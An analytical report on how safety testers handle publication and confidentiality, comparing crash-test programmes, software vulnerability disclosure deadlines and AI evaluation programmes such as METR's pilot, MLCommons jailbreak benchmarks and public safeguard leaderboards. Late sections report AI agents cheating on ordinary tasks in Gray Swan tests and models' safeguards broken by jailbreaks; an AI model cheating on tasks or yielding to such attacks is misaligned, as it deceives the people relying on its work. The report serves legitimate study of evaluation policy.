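Carmakers sometimes pay for the tests, usually so they have a rating to advertise when a new car goes on sale. Being paid by the carmaker could tempt the tester to be lenient, just as being paid by an AI company could tempt an auditor.

Euro NCAP lets makers nominate and pay for their own models, but it decides which version to test. If the model isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP picks cars at random from the factory or from a list of identification numbers. The maker can normally choose the laboratory, though no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row. If inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, Euro NCAP repeats the test at the maker's expense. For that maker's next two models, it also selects cars by a method other than a list, such as from dealers' stock, at least a month after customers start receiving them.

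A carmaker can withdraw its sponsorship of a Euro NCAP test if it pays the costs so far. The car may still be tested, because a Euro NCAP member can take over the sponsorship if the model is still unrated six months after the first cars are registered. In METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, a company that left silently could expect nobody else to examine the same internal systems.

Euro NCAP does allow a maker to keep one kind of poor result out of sight. If a test reveals an unexpected problem, the maker can fix it and pay for a retest, and Euro NCAP then publishes the new result instead of the old one. The maker has to:

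- identify the cause and show that its solution is robust
- change the cars it is still producing
- recall or otherwise update every car already made or sold in the region

The first test must also take place no later than four months after customers begin to receive the car. Owners get the repair, although the public never sees the bad result. This arrangement is much better than a private report that Elm could ignore, because Elm would get confidentiality only after fixing its model.

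IIHS also accepts some tests that makers have run themselves. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), a maker submits video, photographs and sensor data, which IIHS checks before publishing a rating. IIHS keeps the detailed data confidential and destroys them afterwards, so the maker can protect its engineering data even though its rating is public.

That policy doesn't require makers to submit tests that went badly, so IIHS restricts who can use it. A maker with a record of IIHS ratings can submit its own data for most tests of a redesigned model. A newcomer can do so only for the passenger-side small-overlap test, and only after its car has earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. If a maker withholds a bad result, IIHS can still buy the car and test it.

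### What carries over to AI

Crash testers don't need a maker's consent because they can buy the car, confirm that it matches what customers get, and run the test with outside funding and little help from the maker. An AI evaluator can do much the same with a released model, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have shown, and testing doesn't destroy the model.

An evaluator can be less sure with a chatbot than with a car that it is testing the same product everyone else gets. Once Euro NCAP has bought a car, the maker can't secretly swap it for a safer one. A chatbot's model usually stays on the developer's computers, and a developer that recognised the evaluator's account could close it or give it more careful answers. Anonymous accounts would help, just as anonymous purchases help Euro NCAP. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the evaluator can download its own copy.

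AI models also change more often than cars. NHTSA can reuse a rating for years because a car's design stays much the same, but a developer could alter Elm's safeguards the day after a test. The evaluator would have to record which version it tested and repeat the test regularly. Euro NCAP already publishes the software version of each car it tests.

An evaluator can't bypass a developer's consent by buying a model that isn't for sale. Euro NCAP tests only cars from normal production, and it loses little by waiting for them, because a car can't injure its buyers before anyone has bought it. An AI model, however, can do damage inside the company that built it. If a public test would follow release, an evaluator might still get early access by offering the developer a chance to fix faults beforehand. That offer wouldn't persuade a developer that planned to keep the model for internal use.

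Car buyers also have a personal reason to care about crash ratings, which mostly describe their own chance of being hurt. In 1997, none of the first seven cars Euro NCAP tested scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, and Global NCAP suggests makers weren't considering pedestrians when they designed the cars. Many of the people an unsafe AI model could harm are, like pedestrians, not the product's buyers.

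AI evaluators also have no agreed measure of harm. Crash testers convert the forces on a dummy into a probability of serious injury, and researchers can compare the ratings with records of road deaths. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people harmed by Elm's answers. An evaluator can show that Elm's model answers more harmful requests than Dogwood's, but not how much more harm results. For the worst dangers, there may be no cases to count until a disaster has happened.

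## Software security: confidentiality with a deadline, and product tests without rankings

Euro NCAP will keep a car's bad result private if the maker repairs the fault and pays for a retest. Security researchers make software companies a similar offer, but with a deadline. When they find a flaw that could let an attacker in, they tell the company privately and give it a fixed time to release a repair, called a patch. Then they publish the details, whether or not there is a patch. This practice is a form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, though some people use that term only when the company chooses the date.

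### From private report to publication

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports of flaws on to the companies that make the software (vendors). According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if a vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and warn other companies that have built the flawed software into their own products. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

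CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline for publishing a flaw at 45 days after the first report. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing an industry standard. If the vendor disagrees, CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's side. It considers 45 days difficult for a large organisation to meet, but says that without responsible publication, frustrated researchers would release the details themselves to force vendors to act.

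Two other organisations, Project Zero and Anthropic, are shortening their deadlines. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Anthropic reports flaws that its AI models find in other people's software.

| Who publishes | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced changes |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
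| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest |

Both give AI as the reason. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers now find flaws faster, so they are more likely to discover one before the vendor fixes it. They can also work out a flaw almost immediately from its patch. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch so that users could install it, but has dropped that delay as pointless. It has also dropped the 14-day extension for vendors that were nearly finished.

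Project Zero is cutting its deadline in stages because vendors raised objections. Some vendors couldn't yet meet a much shorter deadline and might stop trying. Others might rush to fix the flaws Project Zero reported while leaving worse ones that came without a deadline.

### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. It publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025), but withholds anything that would help an attacker find the flaw. The main aim is to alert companies that use the vendor's code, because they also have to send the patch to their own customers.

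An AI evaluator could adapt this by announcing that it gave Elm its results on 1 March and will publish them on 30 May. Elm could then no longer pass for an untested developer, as low scorers do in Dye's model. If the evaluator made the same announcement about every developer it tested, the announcement wouldn't suggest that Elm had done badly.

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Most vendors meet Project Zero's deadlines. Google Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ updated in July 2025, counts 1,927 flaws since it introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, before users could get a patch.

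For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled how often it released security updates. Project Zero chose these examples itself and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change was due to the deadlines. Vendors may have become faster anyway as attacks grew more common.

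Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, made a more careful comparison, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% daily chance of patching a private flaw would fix about 45% of such flaws within 60 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would fix about 78%.

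Shape of Code (2016), a software blog, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch, and the raw data ran against the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. This result and Arora and colleagues' estimate can both be right if researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. Private flaws would then get quick repairs because they were serious, not because they were private. Arora and colleagues allowed for severity, so their estimate deserves more weight, though researchers may have chosen which flaws to publish for reasons that the records don't capture.

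*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, finds that a vendor left to itself typically patches later than would be best for society, since its customers bear much of the harm. A public body can correct this by shortening the time before publication, but if it allows too little time, attackers get details of the vulnerability before users get the patch.

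Google Project Zero's planned cuts to its disclosure deadline will test this. Its *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had fixed by 3 November. Of these, 38 took more than 30 days to fix, 21 took more than 60 and only three took more than 90. At the same speed, two-thirds would miss the 30-day deadline that applies from 2028. The page also listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest had been open for more than seven months. The threat of publication evidently doesn't get every vendor to fix flaws on time, even when the vendor and the publisher are part of the same company.

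### Why the threat can work in private

A publication deadline can lead a vendor to repair a flaw before anyone outside hears about it. Suppose the repair costs $2 million, and publication would cost the vendor $10 million if the flaw were still open but $0.5 million after a repair. If the report stays private forever, the vendor saves money by doing nothing. With a deadline, repairing the flaw costs $2.5 million in total and leaving it open costs $10 million, so the vendor repairs it. By the time the public learns about the flaw, most attackers can no longer use it.

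The researcher has to carry out the threat to publish only when a repair costs too much or takes too long. If this repair cost $12 million, the vendor would let the deadline pass.

Vendors also have to believe that flaws will be published when the deadline passes. Project Zero had made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases by July 2025. Anthropic has been less strict. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that the company has not yet published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days earlier, and gives the people responsible for the software another 30 days. This may be kind to volunteers who maintain free software, but a vendor that sees several deadlines slip has less reason to hurry for the next one.

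This record concerns the improvement effect and provides almost no evidence about participation, because Project Zero, like the crash testers, doesn't need the maker's consent. An AI evaluator that wanted to test Elm's unreleased model would first need Elm to accept the deadline.

### A flaw report is not a score

Publishing an unpatched flaw may show attackers how to break in. Project Zero argues that this risk is small, since one flaw is usually only part of what an attack needs, but the risk is still a good reason to wait for a patch. A score such as Elm's 38% is much less useful to attackers, so the main reasons to delay publishing it are to be fair to Elm or to give it a reason to improve.

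Unlike a ranking, a set of flaw reports needn't embarrass anyone, since all five developers can repair what the evaluator finds.

Lists of flaws make poor rankings, because the totals depend on where researchers look. Of the 44 open reports on Project Zero's list on 3 November 2026, 33 concerned Apple. Most were about the code that Apple devices use to open images, which suggests that Project Zero had been concentrating on it. A company that isn't on the list may have safer software, or researchers may not have checked it. Comparing products requires putting them through the same test.

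### MITRE's test without a winner

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, has run such a test since 2019 on programs that watch a company's computers for break-ins. Each year MITRE chooses real groups of hackers, imitates their methods in a test network and records which steps each product detects. Vendors volunteer and know in advance which kind of attacker to expect. MITRE publishes the results under each product's name but gives no overall score and declares no winner.

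Vendors have declared winners instead. Suppose three products face the same 100 attack steps. For each step, a product may raise an alert or only record the step in a log that a security team would have to search.

| Invented product | Alerts | Logged only | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 75 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 20 | 2 |

A can advertise the most alerts, B can say it saw 100% of the attack, and C can advertise the fewest false alarms. All three claims are true, but a customer who reads only one of them learns very little.

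Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft each reported 100% by a looser definition of detection. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only the flattering results, used settings that no real customer would want, or treated the test as a contest. In 2024, according to Techzine, some vendors set their products to raise alerts about all kinds of harmless activity, producing more alerts than a real security team could have handled.

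Because MITRE declined to rank the products, the vendors' marketing departments produced their own rankings. AI developers could do the same with any evaluation that reports many measures for each model. An evaluator that doesn't want to name a winner can limit this by choosing one or two main measures before the test and reporting them prominently for every participant.

### Why the vendors left

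The number of vendors in MITRE's main test fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. MITRE published named results without rankings throughout, so a change to that rule can't explain the fall.

Three of the biggest vendors left in 2025, all for similar stated reasons. Microsoft said in June that it wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and new products. In September, SentinelOne (2025) said it would have its engineers focus on its customers' needs, and Palo Alto Networks said it was changing its priorities. Companies often give such reasons when they don't want to disclose the real ones.

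In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that the test took a lot of staff time and conceded that MITRE may have made it too hard that year. MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly meeting at which vendors helped set the test's goals. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, pointed to MITRE's decisions to start counting alerts in 2024, which made noisy products look worse, and to add attacks on cloud systems in 2025. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the test "vendor theater" that took huge resources and brought publicity instead of better security, although CrowdStrike took part that year.

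Techzine reports that about two-thirds of participants detected fewer than half of the attack steps in 2024, and that the weaker vendors had left by 2025. The average detection rate was almost 100% in 2025, compared with around 75% in 2022 and 2023, when about 30 vendors took part. These averages aren't strictly comparable because the attacks differ every year. The 2025 average also reflects which vendors remained, so it doesn't prove that security products had become nearly perfect.

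Strong vendors left too. Palo Alto Networks said it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. It could hardly do better in a third, and a worse result would have given its rivals something to advertise. The promise not to rank vendors did little to remove that worry, because they were expected to rank themselves. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also attributes the departures to vendors' internal priorities and changes in the market.

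Some vendors have since moved to another tester. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British company SE Labs. So Palo Alto Networks, at least, hadn't given up on outside testing. AI developers also have several evaluators to choose from, so a developer that dislikes one test can switch to another and still tell customers that outsiders test its models.

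### Contracts that forbid publication

A software company can also try to stop others from publishing comparisons. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing such results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which became known as a DeWitt clause. The clause lets a company approve flattering comparisons and block the rest, much like a right to redact an entire report.

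Courts don't always uphold these terms. Network Associates, which made the McAfee antivirus program, told customers that they could not publish reviews or test results without its consent. It objected when the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of its firewall, and New York's attorney general sued the company. In 2003 a New York court found the wording deceptive and barred the company from using it.

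The best-known dispute over a security test began in February 2017, when NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, was about to publish named ratings of products that protect computers from attack. CrowdStrike had earlier paid NSS for a private test and was unhappy with how NSS ran it. When NSS obtained CrowdStrike's product through another company for the public test, CrowdStrike cut off NSS's access and asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that NSS had broken their contract and the product's licence. The judge refused, and NSS published its results, giving CrowdStrike its lowest rating, "Caution".

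NSS sued in turn in 2018, accusing CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body of conspiring to restrict independent tests. In 2019, NSS settled with CrowdStrike, withdrew the rating, and accepted that its test had been incomplete and that it had not set up the product properly. NSS closed in 2020.

CrowdStrike's behaviour looks like a lagging company's attempt to hide a bad result, but the result was wrong. The dispute supports giving a developer time to check a tester's work before publication, as METR did in its pilot. A veto would go too far, because CrowdStrike might have used one to block a sound result it disliked. CrowdStrike could also damage the test by switching off access, as an AI developer could by closing an evaluator's account.

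### Deadlines for AI flaws

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI is far behind software security in how outsiders report flaws. They propose a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, and programmes at each developer that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action. They also want shared systems for passing a report to everyone it affects. Such sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on Elm's model may also work on Alder's. But Project Zero generally refuses to share its private reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

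Evaluators could add a deadline to such a system. A deadline would suit a single jailbreak fairly well, since the developer can often block it with a filter. A low score is harder to fix. Elm might need to retrain its model to get from 38% to 5%, and a quick filter might bring it only to 15% while also blocking pharmacists' questions. People would disagree about when Elm had repaired the fault.

Project Zero often had the same argument with vendors, and now sets its publication date regardless of the outcome. An AI evaluator could do the same. Elm would have 90 days to improve on its March result of 38%, and the evaluator would test it again in May with new requests. On 30 May, it would publish both results, whatever the second test found. The evaluator could still keep the successful requests private, permanently if necessary.

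Some faults will take longer to fix than any reasonable deadline allows. Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with vendors whose flaws can't be fixed quickly, and Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. OpenAI's principles for its outside assessors also allow time for repair. But if extensions were easy to get, the developers with the worst results would have the best excuse for one. An evaluator could grant an extension only if the developer limited the harm during the delay, such as by switching off the faulty feature, and could announce the extension publicly. For an open-weight model, a long delay would mainly keep users from finding out about the fault.

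For an unreleased model, the evaluator could publish the result when the model is released or 90 days after delivering its report, whichever comes first. Without the 90-day limit, a developer that used the model only internally could keep the result private indefinitely. Elm might refuse these terms, but they are less demanding than a ranking because Elm can earn a respectable second result without beating another developer.

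## What AI evaluation programmes promised, and who took part

Evidence from hospitals, carmakers and software vendors may not carry over to AI developers, which are few, rich and closely watched by governments. But AI evaluators have run about a dozen comparative programmes, with publication rules ranging from coded names to public rankings. If confidentiality encourages developers to take part, the programmes that offered it should have attracted companies that the others couldn't. Only programmes that needed developers' cooperation can provide evidence of this, and some of the best-known anonymous results come from models that anyone could have tested.

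### Speech tests that nobody could claim to win

AI researchers accepted limits on public comparison long before chatbots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has run speaker recognition tests since 1996. Each system compares a new recording with earlier recordings of a person to determine whether the same person is speaking.

NIST's (2012) rules for that year's round restricted the participants more than they restricted NIST. NIST put charts of every system's results on its website without team names. Teams could publish their own results and reprint the charts unaltered, but they needed another team's written permission to publish a comparison with it. Publicly claiming to "win" was "strictly prohibited", and NIST would exclude anyone who did so from later rounds.

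The teams learned more about each other than the public learned about them. Each team had to send someone to a workshop in Florida to describe its system, or lose its place in future evaluations. The heart surgeons of northern New England had a similar arrangement, in which they met to discuss their results but published nothing.

The rules also made it hard to hide a bad result by leaving part of it out. Teams had to sign up by 1 August, almost two months before they received the test recordings, and answer every trial in the main test, which could contain up to a million trials.

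Participation grew under this system. Greenberg (2024), in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, counts 10 systems in the first round and typically hundreds in recent ones. NIST's *Speaker Recognition Evaluation* page recorded more than 40 research sites by about 2008. But nobody ran the same tests with named results for comparison, and convenience clearly mattered too. *The NIST 2014 Speaker Recognition i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge* reports that the challenge drew about twice as many participants as the 2012 evaluation after the organisers moved it online and replaced the audio recordings with ready-made numerical data.

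NIST later relaxed the anonymity. For a challenge on telephone speech that began in 2020, it published a leaderboard with at least 33 places. Participants could reprint the leaderboard but still couldn't advertise their position on it. Some entries, including three of the lowest six, appeared under codes such as TEAM-QLSB-38, but others near the bottom used ordinary names. So dozens of teams were willing to enter a public ranking, at least when they could use a code and their rivals couldn't advertise the results.

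The stakes were low, though. NIST warned readers not to treat one round as a product test, because participants ran their own systems and submitted only the output. A poor score might embarrass a research team, but it gave customers no reason to think a product was dangerous.

The advertising ban is the part most worth copying. When MITRE declined to rank security products, vendors claimed to have won. An AI evaluator could publish named scores and exclude from the next round any developer that advertised its rank. This would deter developers only if they valued taking part again. The ban wouldn't apply to journalists or to developers that had never joined.

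### Named grades and nameless jailbreaks at MLCommons

MLCommons has published both named and anonymous safety results. Its AILuminate 1.0 benchmark sends chatbots thousands of requests in 12 categories, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and counts the answers that break its standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the grades of 15 systems by name. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none received the top grade, Excellent.

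According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons selected developers for testing without requiring them to volunteer. It chose the four companies of greatest public interest, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and added Mistral for a planned French version. Companies that sponsored the work could also ask to be included.

The grades were also unlikely to cause much offence. The only Poor went to OLMo, an older model from a nonprofit that MLCommons had included as a control to show how hard the test was. Mistral's two models were rated Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. Because the results were named, a customer could see that the filter was worth using.

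The prospect of named grades evidently didn't stop developers from helping to build the benchmark. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta's research division, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have worked on its risk and reliability projects. In return, these organisations had some influence over the test, as carmakers now do at Euro NCAP.

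In October 2025 MLCommons published version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a model handles harmful requests when they are disguised with tricks such as role-play or encoded text. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 39 text models without naming them.

Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so they didn't anonymise their results to win developers' consent. MLCommons limits unfinished benchmarks to such models and reports the results anonymously. Goel and colleagues started from a public list of the top 100 open models and skipped any that didn't run properly, which they considered acceptable because the results would carry no names. Anonymity therefore let them work faster and less carefully than if each result had been attached to a company.

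The test wasn't ready for a ranking either. According to MLCommons, the software that judged the answers had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. MLCommons considered these error rates too high for important decisions.

The public could still see how the models did as a group. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack than without it. Six fell by two grades, including one that went from Very Good to Fair. A company that had chosen that model for its good behaviour couldn't tell from the results that its grade had dropped. MLCommons privately described the attacks to the models' owners, who could then work on a fix.

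Even if the developers had been named, the broad grading bands would have made the results look less bad. On the scale used for these models, a system is Poor if more than 46.3% of its answers are harmful, Fair if more than 23.1% are, and Good if more than 7.7% are. If the five invented developers' percentages came from this test, Alder, Birch and Cedar would be Very Good, Dogwood would be Good, and Elm, with 38%, would be Fair. Elm would still come last, but the label would make it sound mediocre rather than dangerous.

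MLCommons meant the anonymity to be temporary. It planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, with "public leaderboards with identified results". In February, MLCommons (2026) instead released a scheme for classifying attacks, and stressed that this was not a benchmark and had no leaderboard. In June 2026, MLCommons still described the jailbreak benchmark as a de-identified draft. The plans it listed for the benchmark included better judging and wider coverage, but no date for named results.

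There is no sign that developers blocked the named release. The high error rates are reason enough for a delay. But waiting has a drawback, which Goel and colleagues themselves described. They wrote that without good independent measurement, the makers of the most secure systems have little incentive to keep improving their defences, because they can't show customers that their systems are more secure.

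### Coded names from governments

The UK's AI Security Institute also anonymised results when the names did not need to be secret. In May 2024 it reported on five publicly available models, identifying them by colours such as Red and Purple. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In December 2025 its first trends report, which drew on tests of more than 30 models, compared two released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on one, and more than seven hours on the other. The report did not say who had developed the model that took about 40 times as long to jailbreak.

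The institute could have tested public models without asking their developers. But it also wanted early access to the next models from the same few companies, and an evaluator that relies on them for access may prefer not to embarrass them over any model, released or not. So the promise might have increased participation indirectly.

Yet the institute has also published named results with developers' cooperation. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and compared them with named rival models. On one set of hacking exercises, o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models solved 35%. Both developers accepted a comparison with a competitor, although it mostly covered what the models could do, and developers may welcome a high score on that.

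The international network of government AI safety institutes did not need developers' consent for its first two joint tests because it chose open-weight models. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, then Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 across ten languages. The institutes named the models, but they mainly wanted to find out whether teams in different countries would get the same result from the same test. The tests therefore provide evidence about evaluation methods but almost none about developers' willingness to take part.

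### METR's terms, and a refusal with another cause

For its pilot in early 2026, METR needed far more from developers than access to their public chatbots. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped negotiate the agreements, says METR had technical access to the models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed non-public information about the models' abilities and the companies' safeguards. METR wrote each company a private report. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which summarises METR's announcement, says participants could then approve which non-public evidence METR used.

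METR allowed redactions and avoided obvious comparisons. It also let a company leave silently until the company gave that approval, by which time the company could have read METR's private report about it. Nothing suggests that any company left because of a bad report, but outsiders wouldn't know if one had.

METR now also lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, though Amazon wasn't in the published report. Amazon probably took part in a separate assessment, since METR would be unlikely to name a company that had used its right to leave silently. Still, the list of companies that finished the early 2026 pilot doesn't show how many began it.

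METR calls the access it received under the confidential terms "unprecedented". But if the main benefit of confidentiality is that it attracts companies with low public grades, this pilot isn't a clear example of it. METR's four participants included Anthropic, which got the Future of Life Institute's highest grade, but none of the three companies that failed the institute's summer 2026 index. METR may not have invited those three, and it had good reason to begin with the companies that had the most capable internal models.

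Developers can also refuse to take part for reasons that no publication rule would change. In September 2026, news reports said that developers had kept models from the UK institute at the US government's request. The institute already used code names and withheld sensitive results, so offering more anonymity would not have helped. A fall in its participant numbers that month would not have been due to its publication policy.

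### Cooperating with a test that publishes names

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in winter 2025 knew the Institute would publish their grades. But the Institute graded all eight companies in its index, so a company could not avoid a grade by declining to answer.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better test of whether developers accept publicity, because in 2024 the researchers scored only those that agreed to take part. Developers can earn up to 100 points for what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and risks. In 2023 the researchers scored ten developers from public information, and the average was 37. The next year they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did so, knowing that the researchers would publish their scores by name. The average rose to 58. Each company disclosed information on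 an average of almost 17 points that it hadn't made public before.

Some of that rise may be due to selection, since the five developers that declined received no score. The average then fell to about 40 in December 2025, although the researchers had revised the questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for companies that didn't submit a report. And the index rewards disclosure, so a developer could score well by describing in detail a model that is easy to misuse.

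In the summer of 2025, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Neither company produced a ranking, and both warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. But they named the models, and some of the results were unflattering. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, for example, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

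Each company held the other's results, which probably made both more careful to be fair. The arrangement suited two developers that each expected to do reasonably well, and both also take part in most other programmes. Elm would have little to gain from such an exchange with Alder.

Programmes that test public products have included low-scoring developers without having to persuade them to take part. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking, the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Google had taken part in METR's pilot a few months earlier, so a developer can let evaluators into the company and still sell a model with weak safeguards.

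Gray Swan tests each new release and promises to publish every result. By December 2026 its tracker had 78 model reports. Its results also show why an evaluator should name the model as well as the developer. In its test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A single grade for Google would hide most of that difference. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis added another named index, which combines four public tests with one of its own, so a developer that disliked one ranking would now face several others.

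### Practising in private, then publishing the best

A published ranking can also rest on private tests. The website LMArena ranks models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking measures users' preferences, not safety. Developers could try out unreleased models on the site under code names before deciding which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4. They argued that testing many versions and publishing only the best score gave large companies an unfair advantage. LMArena disputed this, saying that all developers could submit as many models as they liked.

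Choosing the best of many versions improves a score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose Elm enters 27 versions of its model in the test of 500 harmful requests, and each would answer 38% of such requests in the long run. Their results would still vary by chance, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The lowest of the 27 would typically be about two standard errors below the true figure, or roughly 34%, so Elm would appear to have improved by 4 points. The apparent gain would be larger on a smaller or noisier test.

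Private practice can mislead, but it benefits the public if one of the 27 versions really is safer and Elm releases it. Elm should then have that version tested again, because the first result is partly luck.

Safety evaluators may soon face the same problem. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers would be able to take private practice tests before release, then an official test that produces verified results. MLCommons also plans a simple risk label for buyers. The label will be more useful if developers have to register an official test in advance and can't discard a bad result.

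MLCommons already has a rule against another way of gaming the results. Under AILuminate 1.0, a developer that advertises its grade must sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same safety features. A developer that breaks the rules can face a permanent ban. The rule stops Elm from using a strict filter during testing and then removing it for customers, but it doesn't show how many attempts Elm made before the official test.

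### What so few programmes can tell us

The table below separates the programmes that needed a developer's cooperation from those that didn't.

| Programme | Promise about results | Consent needed? | Who joined or was tested | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST speaker tests, 2012 rules | No team names on charts, no claims of winning | Yes | Research teams | The range of results |
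| UK–US pre-release tests, 2024 | Named results | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI | How each model compared with named rivals |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange, 2025 | Named findings, no ranking | In practice, for the relaxed safeguards | Both companies | Strengths and weaknesses of each |
| METR pilot, 2026 | Silent exit, redactions, no obvious comparisons | Yes | Four companies stayed | Conclusions about the group |
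| Stanford index, 2024 | Named scores | Yes | 14 of 19 developers | How much each disclosed |
| AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | Named grades and ranking | Only for the survey | Eight graded, five answered | Each company's grade |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Named grades | No | 15 systems | Each system's grade |
| MLCommons jailbreak 0.5 | Names removed | No | 39 text models | 35 got a lower grade under attack |
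| UK institute, May 2024 | Coded names | No | Five public models | All were easy to jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | Named ranking | No | Four models | Which two broke cheaply |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Every result, by name | No | 78 model reports | Each model's results |

In the last five rows, the publication rule could hardly have affected whether the evaluator got its results. Two of those programmes removed the names anyway. MLCommons had a reasonable excuse, since its test was unfinished, but neither case supports the claim that evaluators had to offer anonymity to get their results.

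Among the programmes that needed consent, the most confidential one got the deepest access. This fits the case for confidentiality, but METR also asked for much more than Stanford did and offered several protections at once. Anthropic and OpenAI might have stayed with fewer redactions, or left if METR had ranked them, but nobody offered them those terms. The named programmes show that developers will sometimes accept publicity, at least when they are asked for documents or expect to look good.

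No evaluator in the table changed only its publication rule and then asked the same developers to take part again. MLCommons came closest, but its benchmarks with named and anonymous results tested different models in different ways, and neither required the developers' consent.

Even a proper experiment would be difficult with so few companies. Suppose an evaluator invited eight developers, offering confidentiality to four chosen at random and named results to the other four. If all four in the first group joined but only one in the second, the result would not be decisive. Even if the rule made no difference and the same five developers would have joined under either, chance would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about one time in seven.

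There is even less evidence on whether developers improved. Stanford can show that companies disclosed more in 2024, and FAR.AI and Gray Swan can test later models by the same methods. Outsiders can't use the anonymous results to follow a particular model from one year to the next.

Evaluators could learn more from the programmes they already run. METR could publish how many companies it invited, how many agreed and how many left after reading their private reports. The field is so small that readers might be able to make a good guess at which companies had left, so METR would have to tell companies before they signed that it would publish these totals.

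## Who controls publication when assessors work inside AI companies

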